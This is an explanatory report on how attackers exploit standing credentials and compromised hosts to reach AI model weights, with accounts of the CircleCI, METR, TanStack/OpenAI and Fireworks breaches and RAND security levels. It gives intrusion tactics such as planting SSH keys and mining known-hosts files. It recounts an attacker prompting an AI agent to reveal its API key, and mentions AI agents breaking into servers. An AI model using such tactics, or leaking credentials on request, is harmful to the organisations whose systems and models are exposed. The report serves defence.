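# Persistent authorisation and host compromise: protecting AI model weights and training infrastructure

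## Model weights, training systems and trust in devices

Persistent authorisation is access to a computer system that stays valid after one approval, until someone revokes it or it expires. Examples include a laptop that stays logged in to a work account and a phone that reconnects to a car without a prompt. Organisations depend on it because approving every action separately would halt most work. However, an attacker who takes over a previously approved machine can use its access, because the approval is still valid.

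Much of what an attacker might want from a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) is stored in a small number of files. A model's weights hold most of what its training produced, and many people, programs and machines have standing permission to read them or to run the computers that do. The safety of the weights depends on how the company handles machines that it approved in the past but that someone else now controls.

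### Weights, checkpoints and their copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them step by step to improve the outputs. On disk, weights are large arrays of numbers whose total size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with ten times as many parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, both of which fit on a portable drive.

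A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, containing the current weights and usually the internal state that the training algorithm needs to resume. One run leaves many checkpoints. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model, and with a checkpoint from before safety training, the thief would not have to remove the refusals that safety training adds.

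Storage systems hold the checkpoints and their backups. Training nodes, the servers of a training cluster, load weights into memory, as do the inference servers that answer users' queries. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move these copies back into the data centre.

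Staff with access include researchers who start and inspect training runs and engineers who keep the clusters working. Service accounts, which are identities that belong to programs, launch jobs and make backups automatically. Vendors with access include cloud hosts, contractors and inference providers, and they may hold their own keys. For example, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the coding company Cursor had issued a storage key to the inference provider Fireworks AI, and an attacker who obtained it in 2026 copied data out of Cursor's storage.

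AI agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with software tools, commonly using the credentials of whoever launched them. In May 2025 Thiergart, looking ahead, argued that companies should treat them as a new type of insider threat. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts.

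Few of these people and programs need to read the weight file. A customer who queries a model over the internet never accesses it, and an engineer may only need to restart a server. But an administrator of an ordinary server can read anything its software holds in memory, which on an inference server includes the weights. Anyone who can administer such a server can therefore copy the model in practice, even if the file's access list excludes them.

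### Identity, permission and credentials

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or machine may do. When a researcher opens a checkpoint, the login system authenticates her, and the storage system then checks whether her account may read that file. The login session and the permission can both outlast the need for them. The session may run for weeks, and the permission may stay in place for years after the project has ended.

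A credential is data that a person or program uses to prove an identity or a right. The common kinds differ mainly in what a thief gains by copying them.

- A password is a secret that the user types in. Anyone who learns it can log in, unless the service demands a further proof.
- A session cookie is a string that a website places in the browser after login. The browser returns it with each request, so that the user does not have to log in again on every page.
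- A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds a copy of it. The API keys with which one program calls another over the internet usually behave this way, and so do most session cookies.
- A cryptographic key pair has a private half, which stays with its owner, and a public half, which anyone may have. The owner proves possession by signing fresh data, so the private key never has to cross the network.
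- A certificate is a signed statement from an authority that a given public key belongs to a named person or machine. It normally carries an expiry date.

An API key works for whoever holds a copy, as an accident at Elon Musk's company xAI showed. A member of its technical staff left a key in a public code repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially tuned models, some of them unreleased. A security firm warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. It let a stranger query the models under the employee's identity. As far as the published account shows, it did not give anyone the weight files.

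Key pairs are harder to steal in transit, but they can stay valid for decades. In *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, Ylonen (2019) looked at the keys that people and programs use to log in to servers at dozens of large enterprises. In many of them, about 90% of the authorised keys were no longer in use, left over from departed staff or finished projects, and about 10% gave administrator or similarly privileged access. Some were 10 to 20 years old. Ylonen designed the SSH protocol and founded a company that sells tools for managing its keys, and much of his evidence comes from banks, so the percentages may not apply to an AI company. Old keys can still accumulate there for the same reason, which is that they have no expiry date and somebody has to remember to remove each one.

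### Trust on first use

A key pair only helps if each side knows which public key to expect from the other. Secure Shell (SSH), the protocol administrators use to manage most Linux servers and much of the cloud, dates from 1995, when ordinary servers had no central authority to vouch for their keys. SSH therefore relied on trust on first use (TOFU), in which the client accepts an unknown key the first time it connects to a server and trusts that key on later connections. A connection to a training node works as follows.

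1. A researcher connects to the node for the first time. The node sends its public host key and signs part of the exchange with the matching private key.
2. The SSH program on her laptop finds no record of this node. It displays a fingerprint, which is a short digest of the key, and asks whether to continue.
3. She types "yes", and the program stores the key in a file of known hosts.
4. On each later connection the program compares the node's key with the stored one. If they match, it carries on without a prompt. If they differ, it displays a warning about a possible attack.

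The node also has to authenticate the researcher. Her public key is stored in a file of authorised keys on the node, and her laptop signs each login with the matching private key. The stored key is a second standing approval, in the opposite direction.

After first contact, someone who intercepts the traffic and poses as the node cannot produce a signature that matches the stored key, so the researcher gets a warning instead of a login prompt. First contact has no such protection unless she checks the fingerprint against one that she obtained some other way, and research by Peter Gutmann that Ylonen cited found that users do not. Users also tend to disregard warnings about changed keys. agwa.name's *Short Take* (2020) reproduces an email that told students who met this warning to delete the stored key and connect again. Disregarding the warnings is understandable. Ylonen estimates that an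 organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them a day, typically with new host keys, so nearly every warning there is a false alarm.

Certificates can fix much of this, because a company authority can vouch for a server before anyone connects to it. They do not close the other gap, because a certificate, like a stored key, contains no information about the current condition of the machine that uses it.

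A host is any computer that runs software with access to something, such as a laptop, a server or a training node. Host compromise means that an attacker can run code on a host with the rights of its user or administrator. If the training node is compromised, its host key stays the same, so the researcher's program finds a match and she connects without a warning to a machine that the attacker controls. If her laptop is compromised instead, the private key there still signs the login, and the node opens a session. Encrypting the traffic between the two machines does not help in either case, because both machines must decrypt it to use it.

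According to agwa.name, SSH host keys rarely change, so an attacker who has copied a server's private key can keep impersonating that server until someone replaces the key. Ylonen came across one technically skilled organisation in which 30,000 hosts shared a single host key, so an attacker who stole it from any one of them could have impersonated all the others.

Device pairing follows the same pattern. A user confirms a code once to link a headset to a phone or a desktop program to a messaging account. Both sides store a key or token, and later connections are automatic. Companies usually take more care when they first register a work laptop, but if they check only its identity afterwards, they will keep admitting the laptop after an attacker has compromised it.

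### Zero trust

Corporate networks long applied a cruder version of this trust to whole buildings. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and a machine could reach most internal services because it was inside. Google began to abandon this approach after intruders got into its corporate network in 2009. Its replacement, BeyondCorp, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described publicly in 2014, did not grant access based on network location. Employees reached internal applications through a proxy exposed to the internet. The proxy admitted a request only if the user had logged in and the device was in Google's inventory with a valid certificate. The level of access depended on what Google knew about the user and the device. A laptop with an outdated operating system could lose access to sensitive applications.

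The industry came to call this approach zero trust, a name the analyst John Kindervag had popularised from 2010. In August 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a reference design for it in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. In that design, the system decides whether to grant each request using current evidence about the user, the device and the resource, rather than network location or past approval.

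NIST divides the work between two components. A policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes connections between the requester and the resource. A policy decision point decides whether to allow them. When a researcher's laptop requests a checkpoint, the enforcement point, perhaps a gateway in front of the storage system, forwards the request to the decision point. The decision point checks her identity, the laptop's inventory record and patch status, the sensitivity of the file and any recent signs of an attack, then tells the gateway whether to allow the connection. If the evidence changes during the session, the decision point can order the gateway to cut the connection.

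SSH relies on a key stored at the first connection, whereas zero trust relies on a more recent evaluation of the requester. The organisation decides how recent. NIST's text grants access per session but allows the requester to be evaluated some time before the transaction, so a company can buy zero-trust products and still run sessions that last for days. Ensuring that the evidence is reliable is harder, because a laptop under an attacker's control may keep reporting that it is fully patched. Some designs therefore add attestation, a report on the machine's state rooted in its hardware. The decision point is also a host, and an attacker who controls it can approve any request.

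### Why a stolen copy is different

A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way a company can cancel a stolen password. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and the copy runs on any suitable hardware without contact with the developer.

A stolen model also runs without most of the developer's safeguards. Filters on questions and answers, misuse monitoring and account bans operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The weights do retain the effects of training the model to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can remove these cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta released in 2023, for less than $200 of computing by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model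 unchanged. Yang and colleagues undid safety training with about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards.

These results come from older models, and developers have since tried sturdier methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that filtering dangerous topics out of the training data seems to hold up better, but it calls the techniques for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering as a research goal.

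How much a thief would gain from stealing weights is debatable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who steals them could erase years of technological advantage. The *Singapore Consensus*, however, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, and a rival who can wait that long has less reason to steal. This weakens the commercial case for protecting weights more than the safety case, because defenders use those months to prepare for what the newest model can do. Thiergart adds that sabotage becomes more tempting as competitors draw level. An intruder on a training cluster can corrupt the data or the model without stealing anything.

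There is little public record of actual theft. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that for most AI risks there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are. One early loss of weights was a leak in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company was sharing with approved researchers, became publicly downloadable about a week after release. They have stayed in circulation since.

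The reported intrusion that comes closest to a theft of weights occurred in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and tunes models for other companies. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the last item as incomplete model weights. On 24 October intruders also reached the company's development machines through a third-party cloud host, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). None of these reports establishes that anyone stole a finished model. The affected models belonged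 to customer accounts, so this loss differs from the theft of a leading developer's flagship model.

Coverage from early December 2026 reports no confirmed theft from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, describes both companies as exposed to skilled state hackers but mentions no theft. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because copying leaves the original files in place and the victim may never notice it. A victim that investigates can also be wrong at first. Fireworks initially said that it had found no evidence of access to models or training data, as Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) noted, and corrected itself about a month after discovering the breach.

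## How an attacker on a compromised host uses access granted earlier

The intruder whom Fireworks AI discovered in October 2026 was using the company's own internal credentials. An attacker who controls a host often has no need to break into the next system, because the host already holds keys and open sessions that work there. The attacker can use them in four ways:

- copy a credential and use it from another machine;
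- act through the trusted host itself;
- add a new key or device, so that access survives when the owner changes a password or repairs the host;
- follow the host's stored records of trust to further machines.

One intrusion can involve all four, but each needs its own remedy. Wiping a laptop does not invalidate a token the attacker already copied from it, and cancelling the token does not remove a key the attacker added to a server.

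The software company CircleCI (January 2023), the research organisation METR (2026) and OpenAI (May 2026) have each described in some detail how this happened to them. None of the incidents was a theft of model weights, but they are relevant because each began with one or two machines and ordinary standing access, which AI companies also rely on to protect weights. All three brought in outside security specialists, but each wrote its own account, and outsiders cannot check most of the details.

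### Copying a credential for use elsewhere

A program can only use a credential that it can read, and an attacker with the same user's rights can usually read it too. Browsers store session cookies on disk, command-line tools keep API keys in configuration files, and SSH private keys normally sit in the user's home directory. Users can encrypt a private key with a passphrase, but many don't. In *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, Schechter, Jung and colleagues checked 447 private-key files and found that 276 (61.7%) were unencrypted.

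Encrypting an SSH private key with a passphrase protects it less once an attacker controls the host, because malware can record the passphrase as the user types it. Many users also run an SSH agent, which keeps the unlocked key in memory so that they need not retype the passphrase. An attacker with sufficient rights can read that memory.

A system that accepts bearer tokens assumes that whoever presents a token is the person or program that received it. This assumption fails as soon as a second copy exists. Two-factor login, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, does not protect a copied session cookie, because the website issues the cookie after the user has passed both checks.

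Copying a credential file leaves little trace on the host, since legitimate programs routinely read the same file. Defenders are more likely to detect the theft in the logs of the service that receives the credential. These may show one session in use from two places, or a token being used to call functions that its owner's program never calls. A request from a commercial data centre is suspicious if the employee normally works from home. None of these signs is conclusive, because staff travel and use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their location.

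An intruder got into CircleCI using a stolen session cookie. The company runs a service that automatically builds and tests its customers' software, and it stores many of their keys and tokens so that the service can reach their other systems. On 16 December 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. CircleCI (2023) later found that the malware had stolen the cookie for a single sign-on session, in which one login opens many internal services. Because the engineer had already completed two-factor login, the attacker could use the cookie to impersonate the engineer remotely.

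The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for the production systems that serve customers. The attacker used this privilege to get from the laptop, which did not hold the customers' secrets, into some of the production databases. The attacker apparently looked around on 19 December, and on 22 December copied out customers' tokens, keys and other settings. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker also extracted encryption keys from the memory of a running program.

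On 29 December, a week after the copying, a customer alerted CircleCI to suspicious use of a token for GitHub, the platform where the customer kept its code. CircleCI began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December, and by 4 January it had traced the entry path. That afternoon it closed the engineer's access and, two hours later, production access for nearly all other employees, although it had no evidence that their accounts or devices were compromised. That evening it replaced the production servers and told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. It revoked API tokens over the next two days and finished replacing the GitHub tokens on 7 January.

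These measures shut the attacker out of CircleCI, although the last unauthorised activity in its production records had occurred 13 days earlier. The attacker still had the stolen keys, which worked on systems that CircleCI did not run. Those copies would be useless only once the keys were replaced, and customers had to replace many of them themselves. Fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into such systems when CircleCI published its account. The real number may be higher, since CircleCI could not see those systems and relied on customers to notice intrusions.

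CircleCI reconstructed the sequence of events from authentication, network and system logs. It published a list of the data centres and VPN providers the attacker had used, then added alerts for the patterns it had found. Employees who kept production access now had to pass a further check (step-up authentication), so a stolen session alone would no longer be enough to reach production. The company declined to blame the engineer, calling a security incident "a systems failure".

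### Acting through the trusted host

Some credentials are hard to copy because the private key never leaves a chip in the device. But an attacker who controls the device can make it use the key, so they don't need a copy. Suppose a researcher's laptop has such a key and an open session with the storage system that holds checkpoints. Malware on the laptop can request a checkpoint through that session, and the request will come from the researcher's account, on an enrolled device, at the usual network address.

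An attacker can misuse an SSH user's private key without putting malware on her laptop. A user who logs in to a server can let programs there send signing requests to the SSH agent on her laptop, so that she doesn't have to copy her private key to the server. An attacker who controls the server can send signing requests too. Schechter and colleagues noted that most agents did not verify what the user had meant to authorise. She might believe she was approving a source code update when her agent was signing the attacker's login to another machine.

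If the attacker controls the laptop itself, careful use of keys and agents no longer protects the session, because malware on it can read, insert, change or delete commands.

Authorise-once access assumes that the user intended any request from an approved device, but on a compromised host the attacker can make requests too. Asking the user to confirm each action helps only if she can see what she is confirming. The 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which began with a compromised developer machine at its wallet supplier Safe, succeeded because the people approving a transfer saw misleading details on their screens.

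Defenders have fewer clues than with a copied credential, because the address, device and login all look normal. They have to look for unusual behaviour. A laptop that usually opens a few small files may start listing every checkpoint in storage, or a session may continue at four in the morning. A 140-gigabyte download would also be unusual for most laptops. Monitoring software on the laptop may record an unfamiliar program making the connection, but an attacker with administrator rights can disable that software or alter its records. Logs that the storage system and network keep elsewhere are more reliable.

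An attacker using this route must keep control of the host and can act only while it is connected, so disconnecting the laptop ends the access. This limit gives less protection to training nodes and inference servers, because they run around the clock.

### Adding a key or a device

An attacker can use their current access to register a new credential, so that they no longer depend on the original host or credential. On a server, they may add a public key to the file of authorised keys. On an online account, they may create a new API key or enrol a second phone for login codes. The system then accepts the new credential like any other approved one, and changing the user's password does not remove it.

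Schechter and colleagues pointed out that a user's home directory, which contains the list of authorised keys, is sometimes on a file system that many machines load over the network. A key added on one of those machines then works on all of them.

In this case, the owner assumes that someone with authority added each entry on the list of approved keys and devices. An organisation that checks devices carefully when it enrols them may never look at the list again.

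The new entry is evidence of the intrusion, and it must stay in place for as long as the attacker wants to use it. A defender can compare the list with a record of who should have access and raise an alert whenever the list changes. This works badly where nobody has kept the record up to date, because one more unfamiliar key would hardly stand out among unused keys like those Ylonen found.

Attackers add their own public keys to SSH accounts on a large scale. *Catch-22* (Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect these keys from outside the server. When a client offers a public key, most SSH servers respond with a cryptographic challenge only if that key is on the account's list. Someone who has an attacker's public key can therefore test whether a server would accept it, but cannot log in without the private key. The security company Bitdefender supplied 52 public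 keys collected from malware, incident investigations and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract intruders). The researchers offered these keys to SSH servers across the internet, after excluding the roughly 0.2% that responded with a challenge to a freshly generated key that could not be on any list.

They found more than 21,700 systems in 144 countries with at least one of the 52 keys installed. In a later article on the same scans, Munteanu, Fiebig and colleagues (2025) gave a lower figure, more than 16,000 servers, without explaining the difference. One of the affected systems was a core router at an internet provider in central Europe. Both figures are probably far below the true number of servers with attackers' keys, since the scans covered only 52 keys and three common usernames. According to the article, attackers like installing keys because the owner's password still works,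 so they don't trigger alerts about password misuse.

The intruder in the METR incident both copied a credential and added a key. METR tests what AI models can do, sometimes before their release. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, with a web dashboard that AI tools had largely written. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the check, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the dashboard.

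METR (2026) suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching public lists of recently registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal the API key it used to call its model, and added an SSH key to the server to keep access. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to consume credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

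The server could reach only METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards or confidential information from developers, all of which METR keeps behind internal barriers. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one API key. The limits METR had placed on permissions before the attack contained the damage more than detection did.

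The attacker's heavy use of the account went unnoticed for three reasons, according to METR:

1. Its evaluations routinely consume very large amounts of model output. Staff who tested unreleased models were also used to seeing errors about usage limits, many of them spurious.
2. The internal usage dashboard did not show all staff the data on requests that had run into those limits.
3. The credits were free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

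An AI developer could easily have the same trouble. Large, irregular jobs are normal on its systems, so a thief's activity is harder to tell from legitimate use than it would be at a bank.

METR eventually recognised that the increase did not come from an evaluation and traced it to the personal server. It revoked all of the researcher's access, shut the server down after preserving evidence, and replaced the credentials on it. Shutting the server down mattered as much as cancelling the API key, because the attacker could have used the added SSH key to log in again and take any new API key the researcher put there. METR also wiped the researcher's laptop, although it did not report finding anything wrong with it.

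Afterwards METR tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it does not manage, added spending alerts where possible and shortened the life of its credentials. It had further reason for these precautions in May, when attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its public systems. They tried to log in with stolen passwords, obtain login tokens and phish staff. METR found no sign that they had reached any non-public data.

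### Following records of trust to further machines

SSH's known-hosts file also gives an intruder a list of machines the user has logged in to, and a key or password stolen from her is likely to work on some of them. SSH adds new entries at the end, so the last ones are the most likely to be current.

In 2004 an attacker, believed to be one person, used SSH to get into universities, companies, supercomputing centres and military installations. The attacker stole source code for Cisco's routers, and some sites went offline for days. At one site, the logs showed connections to machines listed in a known-hosts file immediately after the attacker read it.

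Schechter and colleagues measured where such files could lead an intruder. They published a script that collected known-hosts entries and public keys from each user account, recorded whether the private keys were encrypted, and disguised the addresses and usernames before sending the results. Volunteers ran it on 173 hosts, 73 of which had university (".edu") addresses. The data covered 2,477 accounts, nearly all on 63 machines whose administrators had run the script for every user. Together the files listed 12,035 different destinations.

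Many entries pointed well beyond the local network. About half of all users had at least one destination whose internet address began with a different number from their own host's, which usually means a separate network. The researchers then treated each entry as a link and counted how many hosts an intruder could reach from a given starting host. The median was over 100 within two steps and about 2,000 within three.

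These figures measure how far the address lists reach. The researchers did not test whether anyone could log in to the listed hosts. They assumed that the attacker had a software flaw that opened most SSH servers, and an attacker with only stolen credentials would get into fewer. But the count could also be too low, because the researchers had files from only 173 hosts and could not follow the lists on any other machine. As a rough indication of the risk from credentials alone, 36% of the destinations appeared in the files of users who also had an unencrypted private key on the same host.

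The best-connected 5% of users had entries for more than 75% of all destinations. Four hosts each had more than 100 users and over 1,000 destinations. The researchers inferred that these were gateways, machines that people log in to in order to reach others. An intruder on a gateway can collect credentials as users pass through. The login servers of a training cluster play a similar role, so a defender with limited time should protect them before ordinary workstations.

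The data are about two decades old and come from volunteers, so the percentages are weak evidence about a present-day AI company. The finding that a few accounts and machines connect most of the others is more likely to apply there.

Administrators tend to approve each connection as if it affected only the two machines involved. The study shows that this is unsafe because an attacker may be able to chain approved connections together. If a laptop is allowed to log in to a gateway and the gateway is allowed to log in to a training node, an attacker on the laptop may be able to reach the node, even though nobody approved that route as a whole.

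An attacker who takes addresses from known-hosts files also leaves less of the evidence that defenders normally look for. Guessing addresses causes many failed connections, which monitoring systems can detect. Schechter and colleagues estimated that one valid entry saves between 10 and 2,000 such guesses. Defenders can still detect the pattern of successful logins, such as a host that connects within minutes to a dozen machines its user has not visited for months, but they need logs from many machines in one place to do so.

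The researchers proposed storing a scrambled digest of each server's name instead of the name. The SSH program can still check a name that the user types, but an intruder cannot read the names directly. OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, added the option in March 2005 but left it off by default. The Linux distribution Debian switched it on in its own configuration, according to a message posted that August in Debian's *Bug#324891* (2005). The protection is limited because an intruder can guess likely names and compare the digests. If the file contains addresses from the local network, fewer than 256 guesses per entry may be enough. The command history on the same host may also contain the names in plain text.

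The 2004 attacker worked largely by hand, and Schechter and colleagues warned that a self-spreading program could do the same much faster. Attackers have since automated such work, and the intruders at Hugging Face in 2026 were AI agents. The malware that reached OpenAI in May 2026 spread through another kind of stored trust, the permission to publish software.

TanStack is a set of open-source components for building websites, which developers download from a public registry called npm. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), TanStack said the attackers had manipulated its automated build system to obtain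 a publishing token at the moment the token was created. They had not stolen a password from any of the project's maintainers.

On a machine that installed one of these versions, the malware searched for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH private keys. According to VPNCentral's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials*, it could also find the packages the victim was allowed to publish and release infected versions of them. The malware could thus use each victim's publishing rights to spread to people who trusted that victim's software.

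OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that two employees' devices were among those affected, and that the attackers accessed a limited set of internal source-code repositories that the two employees could open. The attackers copied out what OpenAI called limited credential material, but no other information or code.

The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows apps, and the company listed its Android signing keys as affected too. A developer signs an app with a private key so that the operating system can verify where it came from. Someone who obtained OpenAI's keys could have distributed a fake ChatGPT app that appeared genuine. OpenAI found no such app, and it reported no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, altered its software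 or misused the stolen credentials. It published these findings on 13 May. The same campaign had hit another company only two days earlier, according to Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, so OpenAI's investigation was probably still at an early stage.

To contain the attack, OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended user sessions, temporarily restricted the release of new code and replaced all credentials across the affected repositories. Every credential has to be replaced, because a single overlooked one may let an attacker return. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), the security company Socket told developers who had installed a malicious version to replace all their secrets immediately, beginning with npm tokens.

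The signing certificates were harder to deal with, because revoking the macOS certificate at once could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine OpenAI apps. OpenAI therefore issued new certificates and scheduled the full revocation for 12 June, which gave users about a month to update. In the meantime, it worked with the platform companies to block new notarisation under the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's automated check of an app before distribution, and macOS by default blocks a newly downloaded app that lacks it. A fake app signed with the old certificate would therefore not have opened unless the user overrode the block. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

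OpenAI had now replaced its macOS certificate twice in two months. The first replacement came after the automated process that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another widely used component, on 31 March. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI flags third-party data issue* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate but replaced it anyway. The company then began introducing safeguards, including a setting that makes developers' machines refuse packages published very recently. It was still rolling them out in May, and the two employees' devices had not yet received the new configuration, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

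## Setting a security target and listing existing access

A company cannot protect every machine equally well, so its security team has to decide which attackers to defend against and find out which machines would be useful to them. The choice of attackers largely determines the cost. An expiry date on a leaked key may stop an amateur, but it would hardly delay an intelligence agency that can get its own agent hired at the company.

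### Choosing the adversary

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes a scale for setting a security target. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists. The report sorts attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind a single operation. Each capacity has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), so a system at SL3 should be able to stop most OC3 operations.

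| Capacity and level | Kind of attack | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but sensitive access |
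| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| OC5, SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The categories describe operations, and one organisation can run several kinds. An operation by a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when the group spends little effort on the target. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run OC5 operations against only a handful of targets.

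RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing that system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI, such as extracting a model through its answers;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps;
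- physical entry;
- supply chain attacks;
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for how likely an operation of each capacity was to succeed with it against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for state attackers, so a company that expects only criminals has less reason to spend money defending against those vectors.

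Several of the vectors exploit persistent authorisation. An attacker may use an exposed credential, extend access they already have, or find an extra copy of the weights with weaker protection. Such attacks can require little skill. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same scale to the theft of research ideas. Their experts judged that even amateur (OC1) attackers could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and the software supply chain, because these attacks mostly depend on the defender's mistakes. Research ideas are found in more places than weights are, so the ratings may overstate how close an amateur would get to a weight file.

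The scores are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5. Published incidents cannot resolve this disagreement, because many of the national security specialists told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

RAND does not say which level a given model needs, so a company has to weigh what a thief could do with the model, who would want it, and how much research would slow under stricter rules. It can also set different targets for different assets. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2. Whatever the target, the company has to cover all the relevant categories of attack, because even excellent login security does not protect an unguarded backup.

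The levels cover only theft, copying and imitation of weights. An intruder who corrupts a training run without taking anything falls outside them, so a team responsible for training infrastructure needs a separate target for sabotage.

### Access to weights at each level

At SL1, the company gives only relevant groups of employees access to the weights, and it logs which account read them and when. A code sent by text message is an acceptable second login factor.

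SL2 requires the company to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Anyone who accesses the weights, or the code that can read them, must use a hardware security key, and use it again for any action more than about a minute after the last login. The security team also tracks which people, devices, services and programs can access which resources, removes permissions they no longer need and looks for stray copies of the weights. These measures are not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

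At SL3, RAND rules out persistent access to the weights. Permissions lapse unless someone renews them, and no outside service has access at all. Even approved staff cannot read the weight file directly, except on an isolated network. They work through software that returns the model's answers or a limited amount of other output. RAND caps the number of people in each role:

- 100 may run their own code on the weights with limited output;
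- 50 may use an isolated network with direct access;
- 20 may make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

These rules also limit what an outsider can do from an employee's compromised laptop. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

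SL4 moves the most important protections into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

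### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The team includes Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

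The March 2026 document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft with no legal force. It is an overlay on NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies use. An overlay adds requirements to existing controls or specifies details they leave open. For instance, under NIST's text an organisation decides which actions need two people's approval, and the draft prioritises operations involving protected models or the keys to them.

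The draft overlay covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting. Most of the ordinary controls are to come in later versions, so a company could follow the whole draft and still fall well short of SL5. The draft does address sabotage and loss of service as well as theft, and it protects research software as well as weights. Each company decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

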